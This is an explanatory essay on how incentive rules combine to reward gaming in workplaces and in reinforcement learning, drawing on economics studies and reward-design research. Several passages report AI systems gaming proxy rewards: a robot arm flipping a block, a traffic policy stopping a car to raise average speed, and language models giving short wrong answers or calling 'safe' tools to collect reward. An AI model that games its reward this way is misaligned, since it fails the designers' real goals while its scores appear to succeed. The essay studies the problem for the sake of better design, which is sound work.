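# How interacting incentive rules produce reward gaming, in organisations and in reinforcement learning

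## Incentive rules, proxy rewards and what it means for rules to interact

An incentive scheme is a set of rules that attach rewards or penalties to observable events. Employers write these schemes for workers, regulators write them for firms, and engineers write them for the computer systems they train by reward. Most schemes have several rules. Each may look sound when checked separately, but together they can reward behaviour that nobody wanted, such as hiding a defect instead of reporting it.

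In both organisations and reinforcement learning, the designer is whoever writes the rules, and the agent is whoever or whatever responds to them, such as a worker, a firm or a learning system. An incentive rule attaches a reward or penalty to an observable event, and the incentive scheme is all the rules that apply to one agent at the same time. The true objective is what the designer wants. Often nobody can measure it, so the designer rewards a measurable quantity instead, called the proxy reward.

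Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, give the example of a car trip. One objective is to avoid collisions, and they suggest peak acceleration or jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes) as a measurable proxy. The two mostly go together, but a car that brakes hard to avoid hitting a pedestrian scores badly on the proxy even though it meets the objective.

### Reinforcement learning and the weighted sum

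Reinforcement learning trains a computer system, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent observes a situation, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Its policy is how it chooses an action in each situation. The return is the total reward that a policy collects, usually with later rewards discounted, so a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. Training makes actions that led to more reward more likely, which pushes the policy towards a higher return. Anything the designer wants but leaves out of the reward has no effect on which policies score well.

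Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another. The policy received the joint angles and brick positions, and set the speed of every joint 150 times in a 7.5-second run. The arm learned nothing when they rewarded only the finished stack, because random movement almost never produces one. They then added rewards of 0.125 for reaching the brick and 0.25 for lifting it, compared with 1 for stacking it, but the arm got no further than grasping. It learned the whole task only when they also rewarded it for carrying the brick closer to its destination.

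Each such component is a reward term, the counterpart of one incentive rule. The usual way to combine k terms is a weighted sum:

R = w1 r1 + w2 r2 + ... + wk rk

Here r1 is what the first term measures, w1 is its weight, and so on. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a cleaning robot that earns 1 for the attic, 2 for the bedroom and 3 for the kitchen, so cleaning the attic and the kitchen earns 4. Shi and Knox defend the linear form because it is easy to compute with and easy to read, and because a designer who needs a nonlinear relationship can build it into one of the r's. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) lists weighted sums, with weights tuned for each project, among the standard ways to combine rewards for training large language models.

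### Misspecification and gaming

Goodhart's law is the general warning about proxies: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The British economist Charles Goodhart made the point about monetary policy in 1975, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern used this wording in 1997. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* how this happens in training. Early on, outputs with a high proxy reward are better. Strong optimisation then pushes the policy towards outputs that were rare in the data behind the proxy, where the proxy reward no longer tracks quality.

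The law is too strong if taken literally. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine deliberately faulty proxy rewards for four simulated tasks: road traffic, a COVID response, insulin dosing and an Atari game. They trained agents on each proxy and scored them on the true reward. The true reward fell in five of the nine cases but not in the other four, although those proxies were just as faulty as written.

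That result is why reward misspecification and reward gaming need separate terms. Reward misspecification is a mismatch between the proxy reward and the true objective, and it exists before any agent acts. Reward gaming, also called reward hacking or specification gaming, is behaviour that raises the proxy reward in a way that fails or harms the true objective. The cleaning robot shows how a reward can be misspecified without being gamed. Suppose all three rooms matter equally, but the designer rewards cleaning only the attic and the bedroom. The reward wrongly ignores the kitchen, yet no change of plan that raises the robot's reward leaves the house dirtier. If the designer rewards cleaning only the attic, the robot earns more for cleaning the attic than for cleaning the other two rooms, even though this leaves the house dirtier. In the terms of Skalse and colleagues, that proxy is hackable.

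Misspecification can also do harm without any gaming. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that training can stall around a bad output whose proxy reward is above the policy's current average but below that of the best output. A harmless fault may also become harmful. One of the four proxies that Pan and colleagues marked as benign, a reward in the Atari game that gave too little weight to smooth movement, lowered the true reward when they trained the agent for longer.

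In a much-cited case of gaming, Popov and colleagues trained a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one. According to Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, the designers rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face when the arm was not touching the block. The arm earned the reward without stacking by flipping the red block upside down, which put its bottom face on top. Popov and colleagues attribute the behaviour to a grasping reward calculated from the wrong reference point on the brick. Both accounts attribute the gaming to a single faulty rule. Krakovna and colleagues blame the specification and not the learning algorithm, which did its job by finding a policy with high reward. A better rule would have required the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block.

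### The removal test

Other gaming has no single faulty rule behind it. A designer can test for this by removing one rule at a time, leaving the others in place, and checking whether the bad behaviour still has an advantage, meaning that it leaves the agent better off than the behaviour the designer wanted. An interaction effect is behaviour that has this advantage under two or more rules together and loses it when any one of them is removed. Flipping the block loses its advantage without the faulty height rule but keeps it without the other rules, so it is not an interaction effect.

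The following invented example applies the test. A factory worker finds a defect and can report it or hide it. Under rule A, the factory pays him 2 for each unit made. Under rule B, the line stops for each reported defect, and each stop loses 30 units of output. Hiding a defect takes effort worth 5 and carries a 10% risk of a fine of 200, so its expected cost is 5 + 0.1 × 200 = 25. The table gives his costs, assuming he weighs only money and effort and treats a 10% risk of losing 200 as a loss of 20.

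| | Line keeps running | Rule B: line stops for each reported defect |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | Reporting costs 0, hiding 25: he reports | Reporting costs 0, hiding 25: he reports |
| Rule A: 2 per unit | Reporting costs 0, hiding 25: he reports | Reporting costs 60, hiding 25: he hides |

A worker on a fixed wage loses nothing when reporting a problem stops the line. If he is on piece rates but the line keeps running, reporting costs him nothing either. He reports the problem in both cases. But when he is on piece rates and a report stops the line, reporting costs him 30 × 2 = 60, and hiding the problem saves him 35.

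The fine is a third rule, but it isn't part of the interaction. Without it, hiding would cost only 5, which is still more than nothing under A or B alone and less than 60 under both.

By reporting, he loses the pay per unit times the units lost, so he loses nothing if either is zero. This is why someone who reviews each rule separately finds nothing wrong. The size of the rules also matters, because he hides only when the loss exceeds 25. With a stop of 30 units, any piece rate above about 0.83 is enough to make him hide. With a piece rate of 2, a stop of 10 units would cost him 20, and he would go on reporting.

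Rule B governs how the factory runs and pays nobody. It becomes a penalty only because, under rule A, lost output means lost pay. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides reward hacking into cases where the reward signal is flawed and cases where the environment leaves too much open, and adds that the boundary is fuzzy because rewards and environment together define the task. The line stop falls on that boundary. A designer who audits the pay formula but not the stopping procedure will miss the penalty.

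Two rules cannot produce an interaction effect if the agent chooses only between gaming and honest behaviour, gaming takes no extra effort, and each rule pays the same for a given behaviour whatever other rules are in force. Under these conditions, if gaming gains nothing under either rule alone, it gains nothing under their sum. An interaction therefore requires at least one of the conditions to fail. In the factory, the third fails because rule B changes how many units rule A counts. An interaction can also arise when gaming takes a fixed amount of effort. If that effort is equivalent to 25 and each rule pays 15 for gaming, then gaming is worthwhile only when both rules are in force. Where the agent has more than two options, a bad compromise can rank second under each rule but first under their sum.

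Some failures of combined rewards are therefore not interaction effects in this sense. Li and colleagues trained a small language model with one reward for a correct answer and another for an answer shorter than 200 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Asked for a remainder in a division problem, the trained model gave only a wrong guess, eight tokens long. The brevity rule is enough to reward that guess, since a short wrong answer would still earn the full brevity reward if the correctness reward were dropped. Li and colleagues attribute the failure to the aggregate rather than to either reward, since it can arise even when both are legitimate. That is a fair description of how training went wrong, but the failure is of a different kind from an interaction effect. It occurs because, when the rewards are summed, training can favour the easy one at the expense of the hard one.

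Popov and colleagues report a case that is harder to classify, because two rules appear to be involved. Their robot arm sometimes held the brick without stacking it, because the grasping reward would have ended before the stacking reward began. The test again points to one rule, since holding on would have earned just as much reward if there had been no stacking reward at all.

Engineers run a version of the test called ablation, in which they remove a reward term, retrain the model and compare the results. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) does this for a language model learning to call software tools, setting each of five reward terms to zero in turn. Without the term for the quality of a call's arguments, the model's score fell by 4.2 points on one benchmark and rose on another, apparently because it went back to making calls aggressively. In *TIER* (2026), removing a term led to gaming.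 The reward included one term for tool calls that parse correctly and another for calls that execute. Without the parsing term, the model sent most queries to a few "safe" tools that reliably ran, collected the execution reward and answered wrongly. This is the reverse of the factory example, because the missing rule had been preventing the model from gaming the other one.

Retraining is an imperfect substitute for a payoff table because it shows what the agent happened to learn, not which behaviours earn reward. When Popov and colleagues left only the reward for the finished stack, stacking still earned 1, but the arm never learned to do it. Retraining is also slow because each term needs a separate run. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of lessons from training language models, reports that its single-term removals are not all finished and calls its map of what each term does a design hypothesis.

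### Wrong weights, wrong concept, wrong scope

In 2022 Pan and colleagues sorted misspecified rewards into three kinds, which they illustrated with road traffic. In misweighting, the proxy includes the right things in the wrong proportions. For example, the designer cares about both commuting time and hard acceleration, which raises emissions, but penalises acceleration too lightly. In ontological misspecification, the proxy measures the wrong concept, such as average speed instead of commuting time. In their simulation, a large policy exploited this difference by stopping the car it controlled on the slip road, so that the many cars on the highway never had to slow down for it. Average speed rose, but so did average commuting time, because the stopped car never reached its destination. In misspecification of scope, the proxy measures the right thing over too small an area or too short a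 time, as when a city monitors only its highways and pushes congestion into side streets.

Of their nine proxies, five lowered the true reward: one of the four with wrong weights, three of the four that measured the wrong concept, and the only one with the wrong scope. Nine cases are too few to rank the three kinds of error by danger. More recent work classifies gaming differently. Wang and colleagues, for example, sort it by what the model exploits, from surface features of the text to the tests and tools around it.

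The 2022 division classifies how the whole proxy differs from the true objective, regardless of how many rules cause the difference, so an interaction can fall under any of its three categories. Most misweighting fails the removal test, even though it takes at least two terms to get a proportion wrong. For example, removing an acceleration penalty that was already too light increases the reward for hard acceleration.

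The line-stop scheme fits all three descriptions, depending on which repair the designer has in mind. Its weights are wrong because the piece rate is too high for the length of the stop, which a rate below 0.83 would fix. Its scope is wrong because it counts the units that leave the line today and ignores those that customers return a month later. The wrong concept is the most fundamental fault, because rule B responds only to reported defects, while the designer cares about all defects. If an inspector found every defect and the line stopped for each one, a worker would gain nothing by hiding a defect, whatever the piece rate. Lowering the piece rate works only until someone raises it again or the stops get longer.

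## Two rules competing for the same effort

In the factory example, reporting meant stopping the line, which reduced the worker's pay because the piece rate paid only for output. Two rules can also undermine each other without changing each other's rewards if the agent has limited time or energy, because effort on one task then makes effort on another harder.

In *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (1995), an update of his 1975 article, the management scholar Steven Kerr starts from the premise that people find out which activities are rewarded and then do them, or pretend to, often neglecting almost everything else. One of his examples, quoted in the blog post *on folly of universities* (2013), is the university, where society hopes that professors will not neglect their teaching but rewards them almost entirely for research and publications.

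Economists turned this into a theory of how an agent divides effort between tasks. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of teachers paid according to test scores. Critics feared that these teachers would drill the tested skills and stop encouraging curiosity and creative thinking. George Baker's *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (1992) deals with a related problem, in which an imperfect performance measure leads the agent to put effort into the wrong situations. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that choosing an action for each situation is mathematically the same as dividing effort between tasks, so their model covers both problems.

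### How one bonus weakens another

In a simple version of the model, a worker chooses how much effort to put into quantity, e1, and quality, e2. The employer pays a bonus of b1 for each unit of effort on quantity and b2 for each unit on quality. The worker maximises

b1 e1 + b2 e2 - (e1² + e2²)/2 - k e1 e2

The first two terms are his pay, and the rest is the burden of his effort in time and fatigue. The squares make each further unit of effort harder than the last. The number k, here between 0 and 1, measures how much the tasks compete. If k is 0, work on quantity makes work on quality no harder. If k is close to 1, work on quantity adds almost as much to the difficulty of work on quality as it does to that of further work on quantity.

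At the worker's best choice, a little more effort on either task earns exactly what it costs:

b1 = e1 + k e2

b2 = e2 + k e1

The second equation gives e2 = b2 - k e1. Putting this into the first gives b1 = e1 + k b2 - k² e1, and therefore

e1 = (b1 - k b2)/(1 - k²)

e2 = (b2 - k b1)/(1 - k²)

Effort on each task rises with that task's bonus and falls with the bonus for the other task. If a formula gives a negative number, the worker drops that task and sets his effort on the other equal to its bonus. The table shows what he does when k is 0.5.

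| Quantity bonus | Quality bonus | Effort on quantity | Effort on quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Doubling the quantity bonus from 0.5 to 1 ends all work on quality, even though the quality bonus has not changed. The worker puts effort into quality only if the quality bonus, b2, is more than k times the quantity bonus, b1, which here means more than half of it. An employer therefore cannot judge whether a quality bonus is large enough without looking at the quantity bonus. Engineers have a similar problem when they set the weights of several rewards for a language model.

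By the removal test, this neglect of quality is not an interaction effect, because the worker would neglect quality even more readily without the quality bonus. The two rules still affect each other, since a quality bonus of 0.5 produces 0.5 units of effort on quality on its own but none alongside a quantity bonus of 1. Doubling the quantity bonus raises total effort from two thirds to 1, so the harm comes from how the worker divides effort between quantity and quality. The harm is greatest for products that are worthless when defective.

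### Why weak incentives or flat pay can be best

An employer who can measure quality can restore the balance by raising the quality bonus, b2. If he cannot measure quality, b2 must be zero and he can adjust only the quantity bonus.

Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people take some pleasure in work and will do some of it without a bonus. Suppose that on flat pay the worker puts 1 unit of effort into each task, and that his costs rise as he moves away from this point. With k at 0.5, each unit of quantity bonus then adds 1/(1 - k²) = 4/3 units of effort on quantity and takes away k/(1 - k²) = 2/3 of a unit on quality. If effort on quality is worth twice as much to the employer as effort on quantity, the gain and the loss cancel out. The employer still has to compensate the worker for the extra strain, so flat pay is best.

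More generally, let p1 and p2 be what a unit of effort on quantity and on quality is worth to the employer. A bonus of b1 adds b1(p1 - k p2)/(1 - k²) to the value of the work and costs the worker b1²/(2(1 - k²)) in effort. The difference is greatest when

b1 = p1 - k p2

If both kinds of effort are worth 1, the best quantity bonus is 0.5, half what an employer who didn't care about quality would pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom divide this bonus by 1 + rσ²(1 - k²), where r is the worker's dislike of risk and σ² is the random error in measured quantity. A bonus based on a noisy measure makes income unpredictable, and a worker who dislikes risk needs extra pay to accept that.

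The formula qualifies Kerr's complaint about rewarding A while hoping for B. Under these assumptions, the best available scheme does exactly that, paying 0.5 for quantity and nothing for quality. Paying the full 1 for quantity would be the folly. *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B* (Boettger and Greer, 1994) defends such schemes on different grounds, arguing that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once.

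The case for flat pay is stronger when the agent can move attention freely between tasks (k = 1). Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of a home remodelling contractor. The owner can measure whether he finishes on time but not his courtesy or attention to detail, and they assume the job is worth nothing without them. Any bonus for speed would draw all his attention to speed. On a fixed fee, he does as much work as he is content to do and divides it as the owner asks, so the fixed fee is best even if he does not mind risk. This conclusion depends on his willingness to work without a bonus. The previous section's formulas leave out that willingness, so in them setting both bonuses to zero produces no effort.

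As another remedy, Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend giving the tasks that are easy to measure to one worker, with strong incentives, and the rest to another, with weaker ones. They also find support for their model in the contracts that firms choose. Fast-food franchisees paid royalties of at most 10% of sales and kept the rest, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive pay. A franchisee owns the long-term value of the business, so strong incentives to sell today are less likely to make him neglect it. This pattern fits the theory, but it is only indirect evidence of how workers respond to contracts.

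### What happened in factories and packing rooms

A direct test needs quality data that workers believe their employer does not have. Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2013), in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, collected such data in five Chinese factories that made clocks, alarms and GPS devices. The 126 workers did simple jobs such as packing clocks. Factory inspectors normally checked at most 5% of the units and did not record who had made them, so workers had little reason to fear that anyone would trace a defect to them. The researchers hired inspectors to secretly check every unit and record who had made it.

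After a baseline period, each worker spent about a day with a bonus and about a day without one, in random order. The bonus paid for every unit above an hourly target, set on average 24% above normal output. In one session the bonus averaged 25 yuan, on top of a normal day's pay of 60 to 65 yuan. On the day without a bonus, workers received only a letter encouraging them or thanking them for their hard work.

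Hong and colleagues report that, across 2,272 hourly observations, the bonus raised output by 25.6% and the defect rate by 61.3% compared with the baseline. Both figures are differences in logarithms, equivalent to ordinary increases of about 29% and 85%. The defect figure is less reliable because a quarter of the hourly defect rates were zero. Zero has no logarithm, so the researchers added a tiny number to every rate, and they found the result robust to the size of that number. The simple averages, which do not adjust for differences between sessions, also show defects rising, from 0.9% of the possible errors to 1.6%.

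The effect varied sharply with the workers' normal pay, as the table shows. The output figures are converted from logarithms, and the defect rates are simple averages.

| Normal pay | Workers | Change in output with the bonus | Defect rate, baseline | Defect rate, bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat hourly wage | 64 | +65% | 1.9% | 3.2% |
| Piece rate | 62 | +5% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The first group's output rose by about 23% even on the day they received only a letter, so the bonus does not account for all of their extra output. In their main analysis, the researchers found no significant rise in defects that day. The workers could evidently produce more without a clear loss of quality, and the payment for quantity caused the defects.

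Hong and colleagues suggest that workers on piece rates were already close to their limit. The simple model does not predict a smaller response from these workers, because in it a given bonus shifts effort by the same amount whatever the worker already earns per unit. To produce a smaller shift, they assume that each increase in effort is harder than the last by a growing margin. The two groups also did different tasks in different factories, so the difference in pay may not explain the difference in their results. The rise in defects among piece-rate workers was not statistically significant, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a proportional rise as large as the other group's.

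Other studies have found no loss of quality under piece rates. Al-Ubaydli, Andersen and colleagues (2012), in *Carrots that Look Like Sticks*, call the evidence mixed and suggest this is because when a researcher has good data on quality, the employer usually has them too and can punish poor work. Their own experiment used 66 temporary workers, hired for two days to pack letters for a charity. One group earned $9 an hour. The other earned $8 an hour plus 20 cents an envelope, or about $10.60 an hour in total. Assistants checked the envelopes for errors without knowing which group each worker belonged to.

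Under the piece rate, workers packed about 13 envelopes an hour, compared with 14 under flat pay, a difference that could be due to chance. But they made fewer mistakes. Critical errors, such as sending one household's letter to another, fell from 3.4 to 0.3 per hundred envelopes, although the evidence for this weakened once the researchers adjusted for the workers' backgrounds. Errors in a tedious record-keeping task fell from 49 to 20 per hundred, and this result held after the same adjustment.

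Al-Ubaydli and colleagues attribute the improvement to what workers infer from the piece rate. An employer who pays by the envelope must be able to count envelopes, so a worker who knows little about him may infer that he is also good at checking quality. In the effort model, b2 would be the loss the worker expects from poor work, and the piece rate would raise both b1 and b2. Quality improves if b2 rises by more than k times the rise in b1.

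The researchers tested this explanation in a laboratory game with students, where quantity and quality could each be 1 or 2. When a computer chose the pay scheme at random, workers on piece rates chose lower quality than workers on flat pay (1.2 against 1.4 on average, in the version with fixed roles). When managers chose the scheme, knowing whether they could detect poor work, quality was higher under piece rates (1.8 against 1.3). The researchers also concluded that gratitude for higher pay was probably not the cause, because doubling the envelope packers' flat wage to $18 an hour did not significantly change their speed or their errors.

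The laboratory game supports the explanation better than the packing-room experiment does. The theory predicted that quantity would also rise in the packing room, but it did not. Packing one more envelope an hour added only about 2% to a worker's pay, so the piece rate gave little reason to rush, and the experiment is weak evidence of what a strong quantity bonus would do. In the laboratory game, the managers who could detect poor work were also the ones who could offer piece rates for free, so the game shows that people draw the inference when it is correct.

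The two field results are compatible because the Chinese workers, unlike the temporary workers, knew from experience how rarely anyone checked their work. The Chinese workers therefore learned nothing new about inspection from a letter about a bonus.

### When the proxy leaves something out

A trained system's goals can compete even if it never tires, because they may depend on the same limited resource, such as screen space or a user's attention. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a robot that changes the world on a person's behalf. The person cares about L attributes of the world, but the proxy reward includes only J of them, where J < L. More of any attribute is always better for the person but always uses more of a shared, limited resource. Each attribute has a minimum value. The robot keeps raising the proxy reward towards the highest value that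 the resource limit allows.

If the robot settles in a final state, every attribute that the proxy leaves out ends up at its lowest value. If one of them were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and spend the shared resource this frees on an attribute that the proxy rewards. The proxy reward would rise, so the robot could not yet have reached its best state.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content. The designer cares equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but uses a proxy that rewards only the first two. The squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100, so the best state has 5 of each, for a total value of 20. Suppose the system starts with 1 each of revenue and engagement and 7 each of diversity and well-being, a total of 16. As it shifts resources towards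 revenue and engagement, the total first climbs to 20, which would make the proxy look sound. The total then falls to about 14, when revenue and engagement reach 7.1 each and the others reach zero.

The system cuts diversity and well-being only because the attributes share a limit. If each attribute had its own limit of 5, the system would raise revenue and engagement to 5 and gain nothing by cutting the other two. This corresponds to k = 0 in the effort model, where a bonus for quantity does not affect quality.

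Even with a shared limit, an incomplete proxy need not be disastrous. In the example, the loss stops when diversity and well-being reach zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can exceed any given amount if an omitted attribute can fall far enough and each trade eventually loses more value than it gains, for instance because extra revenue matters less and less. If each unit of diversity given up always produced an equally valuable unit of revenue, the system could keep trading forever and the person would lose nothing.

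A NeurIPS reviewer of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) objected that the result depends heavily on the assumption that more of everything is always better, and that the setting is too restricted to apply directly to any real reinforcement learning problem. The theorem also assumes that the robot optimises the proxy fully, while real training often stops well short of that. The theorem therefore identifies the direction in which optimisation pushes a system, but cannot predict how far a particular system will go.

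The economists' remedy of weaker incentives does not carry over directly to reinforcement learning. Halving both bonuses makes a worker do less, but halving every reward leaves a trained agent's best policy unchanged, because its objective includes no penalty for effort. The nearest equivalent is to limit how far the agent optimises. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, among others, for this approach.

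Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two other remedies. The first is to make the robot hold constant every attribute the proxy omits, so that it cannot improve the proxy by running those attributes down. A NeurIPS reviewer objected that this could do damage in a changing world, because a robot told to keep a growing tree at the same height would have to keep cutting it. The second remedy is to update the proxy regularly so that it always covers the attributes that matter most at the time. This works in the model if the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for the person to react. But the same reviewer pointed out that choosing those attributes requires knowing the person's true preferences, and a designer who knew them could reward them directly.

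## Rewards that make it pay to hide defects

In the line-stop example, a worker on piece rates loses 60 by reporting a defect and only 25 by hiding it. An employer who wants honest reports has to close that gap of 35, either by increasing what the worker loses by hiding a defect or by reducing what the worker loses by reporting one.

Suppose the worker earns w per unit, a stop loses L units, and the employer pays him s for the stopped time. Hiding takes effort c and carries a probability p of a fine F. He hides the defect when

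wL - s > c + pF

With effort worth 5, the expected fine has to rise from 20 to more than 55 to restore reporting, since at exactly 55 the worker is indifferent between reporting and hiding a defect. If the fine stays at 200, audits must catch more than 27.5% of hidden defects. If audits still catch only 10%, the fine must be more than 550. The employer can also change both. For example, if audits catch 20%, the fine must be more than 275.

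The other repair is to pay for the stopped time. If the worker receives his piece rate for the 30 lost units, a total of 60, he loses nothing by reporting. A payment of 35 would be enough to make him indifferent between reporting and hiding the defect, but he would still lose 25 by reporting it. A payment above 60 would give him a reason to invent defects. The table compares the repairs and shows what happens if the employer later raises the piece rate.

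| Repair | Piece rate of 2 | Piece rate of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Reporting costs 60, hiding 25: he hides | Reporting costs 90, hiding 25: he hides |
| Audits catch 30% | Reporting costs 60, hiding 65: he reports | Reporting costs 90, hiding 65: he hides |
| Fine of 600 | Reporting costs 60, hiding 65: he reports | Reporting costs 90, hiding 65: he hides |
| Stopped time paid in full | Reporting costs 0, hiding 25: he reports | Reporting costs 0, hiding 25: he reports |

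Even with audits and fines, an honest worker loses 60 for every defect he reports. He reports only because hiding the defect would leave him worse off, and a higher piece rate is enough to reverse that. He also has a reason not to look for defects, because a fine for deliberate hiding does not apply to a defect he never noticed. Paying him in full for stopped time removes both problems. The factory then bears the cost of the lost output, and it also decides how long a stop lasts.

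### Bonuses for low injury rates

Many employers reward workers for safety, and some of these rewards penalise injury reports in the same way. Lean Blog's *The Pitfalls of Safety Bonuses in Lean Factories* describes a US factory that paid a monthly bonus for meeting a set of targets. If anyone reported an injury or a safety problem, the team lost that month's bonus, so workers stopped reporting problems whenever they could get away with it. The story is second- or third-hand, so it illustrates the mechanism but is poor evidence of how common that mechanism is.

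If the bonus and the forfeit count as separate rules, hiding injuries is an interaction effect, because a report costs the team money only when both rules apply. A scheme that pays $100 to each worker with no reported injuries also leads workers to hide injuries, but through a single faulty rule.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, surveyed a representative sample of manufacturing sites with at least 11 workers for its report *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012). It estimated how many sites had each of two kinds of safety incentive programme in 2010. Rate-based programmes reward low rates of reported injuries, while behaviour-based programmes reward actions such as suggesting a safety improvement.

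| Rule | Share of sites | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Either kind of safety bonus | 25% | 21–30% |
| Discipline for unsafe behaviour | 69% | 62–76% |
| Drug and alcohol tests after an incident | 56% | 49–63% |

About 22% of sites had a rate-based programme, and 14% had a behaviour-based one. Only 0.3% had a rate-based programme without any of the other rules. So at many sites with a rate-based programme, a worker who reported an injury could lose a bonus and also face a drug test or a disciplinary hearing. A manager who looked only at the size of the bonus would underestimate the worker's reasons not to report.

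Pressure can also come from outside the site, because some companies ask a manufacturer for its injury rate before signing a contract. Among contract manufacturers that had received such a request, 38% had rate-based programmes, compared with 13% of those that had not. The survey cannot show that the requests caused the difference.

GAO interviewed more than 50 experts and industry officials, and several thought rate-based programmes may discourage workers from reporting injuries. They expected workers to hide injuries most when the injury is minor, the reward is large, or a whole team loses its reward over one person's injury. In the last case, colleagues have a reason to press the injured worker to keep quiet.

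Few studies had tested this. GAO found 26 relevant studies published between 2001 and 2011, of which six evaluated safety incentive programmes and only two tested for an effect on injury reporting. Neither found an effect. But one examined behaviour-based programmes, which the experts were not worried about. The other surveyed nurses in two states about how often people at their workplaces reported injuries, and nurses may not know about injuries their colleagues hid. These results are too weak to show that rate-based bonuses are harmless.

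The evidence that safety bonuses work has a similar weakness. Three of the six studies found that some kind of programme reduced injury rates, but recorded rates also fall when workers report fewer of their injuries. Researchers would need workers' medical records to tell the difference, and they generally cannot see them. GAO found only one study of drug testing after accidents, at a large retail chain, and it found signs that the tests discouraged workers from reporting minor injuries that were easy to hide.

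Unreported injuries also weaken inspection. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, uses employers' injury records to decide where to send inspectors. It also exempts some employers with low injury rates and good safety systems from routine inspections. A site that successfully hides injuries therefore lowers p, the risk of getting caught in the break-even calculation, and with it the expected penalty for hiding more. Without waiting for better research, OSHA barred rate-based bonuses from one of its exemption programmes in 2011 and, as GAO later recorded, extended the ban to a similar programme for small employers in 2013.

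### When the person who reports takes the blame

Laboratory experiments let researchers see the mistakes that people hide. In *The Honesty Penalty*, Sloof, Tait and van de Ven (2026) study teams of two workers and a manager. Each worker privately learns whether he has made a mistake, then decides whether to disclose it. The manager chooses between an ambitious project, which pays well if it succeeds but always fails after a mistake, and a backup project with a modest, certain payoff. Everyone on the team receives the same payoff, but the manager can then deduct money from either worker at no cost to himself.

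In their model, the deduction has two parts. Blame rises with the gap between what a successful project would have paid and what a failed one pays, and it falls mainly on the worker who seems responsible. Credit for honesty reduces the deduction in proportion to what the report saved. Let m be the chance that a worker makes a mistake and r the chance that he discloses it, so the other worker makes a report with probability mr. Let G be what each person gains when the manager switches from a failing project to the backup. If the manager would otherwise choose the ambitious project, a worker who has made a mistake gains on average

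(1 - mr)G - H

by disclosing it. Here H is the honesty penalty, the extra deduction he can expect if he reports the mistake instead of hiding it. His report changes the manager's choice only if the other worker stays silent, which is why G is multiplied by 1 - mr.

Reporting a defect helps both workers, but the blame falls mostly on the one who reports it. If managers give honesty moderate weight, a report lowers the team's total deduction but raises the reporter's own. Each worker would then prefer that the other report the defect.

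Sloof and colleagues predicted that managers would blame workers more when a mistake lost a larger payoff, so workers would hide the mistakes that disappointed managers most. They first asked 243 people to imagine managing a mechanic who makes a servicing mistake. If he discloses it, the factory still earns $400 that day, but if he hides it, the machine breaks down and the factory earns nothing. Some participants read that a good day brings in $600, and others read $10,000. Participants then chose a bonus for the mechanic, knowing that the average bonus was $1,000.

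| What happened | Bonus when a good day earns $600 | Bonus when a good day earns $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The mechanic disclosed a mistake | $874 | $674 |
| The machine broke down and he disclosed nothing | $408 | $377 |

The imaginary managers treated an admitted mistake more harshly when the stakes were higher. But the mechanic still did better by admitting it, so they imposed no honesty penalty.

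The first laboratory experiment had 264 participants and paid them real money. Workers did simple sums and named the ink colours of words that spelled other colours, a task that looks easy but produces many errors. The ambitious project paid each team member €10 or €20 if it succeeded and €2 if it failed, and the backup project paid €4. The manager could deduct up to €2 in total from the two workers.

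Workers made mistakes in 51% of rounds and hid 34% of them. A worker who was the only one to disclose a mistake lost €0.54 on average, while one who hid a mistake that a colleague's report helped to cover lost €0.09. The honesty penalty averaged €0.18 across all cases.

That penalty is too small to explain the hiding. A worker could expect his colleague to report a mistake in about a third of rounds (0.51 × 0.66). In the other two thirds, his own report would usually move the team from €2 to €4, so on average it was worth about €1.30. Sloof and colleagues suggest that workers wanted to look competent, even to strangers in an anonymous experiment, though they did not test this directly. If they are right, the break-even calculation is incomplete, because paying a worker for stopped time removes his financial loss from reporting, but he may still be embarrassed.

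Free-riding on the other worker's honesty is a less convincing explanation, although Sloof and colleagues give it prominence. Hiding made financial sense only if a worker was almost certain that his colleague would report. In the second experiment, workers who expected more honesty from others were more likely to disclose their own mistakes, which is the opposite of free-riding. However, they stated their expectations after they had played, so some may have been making excuses for themselves.

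The second experiment raised the limit on deductions to €12 and widened the gap in stakes, with a successful project now paying €8 or €40. Its 144 participants hid 43% of their mistakes. The average honesty penalty was €0.17, which could be due to chance. Contrary to the prediction that motivated the study, higher stakes did not lead to more hiding or harsher treatment of honest workers in either experiment. In the first experiment, Sloof and colleagues also tried keeping the same team together for ten rounds, but this did not help. Across both experiments, workers hid about 30% of their mistakes in the first round of a block and 45% in the last.

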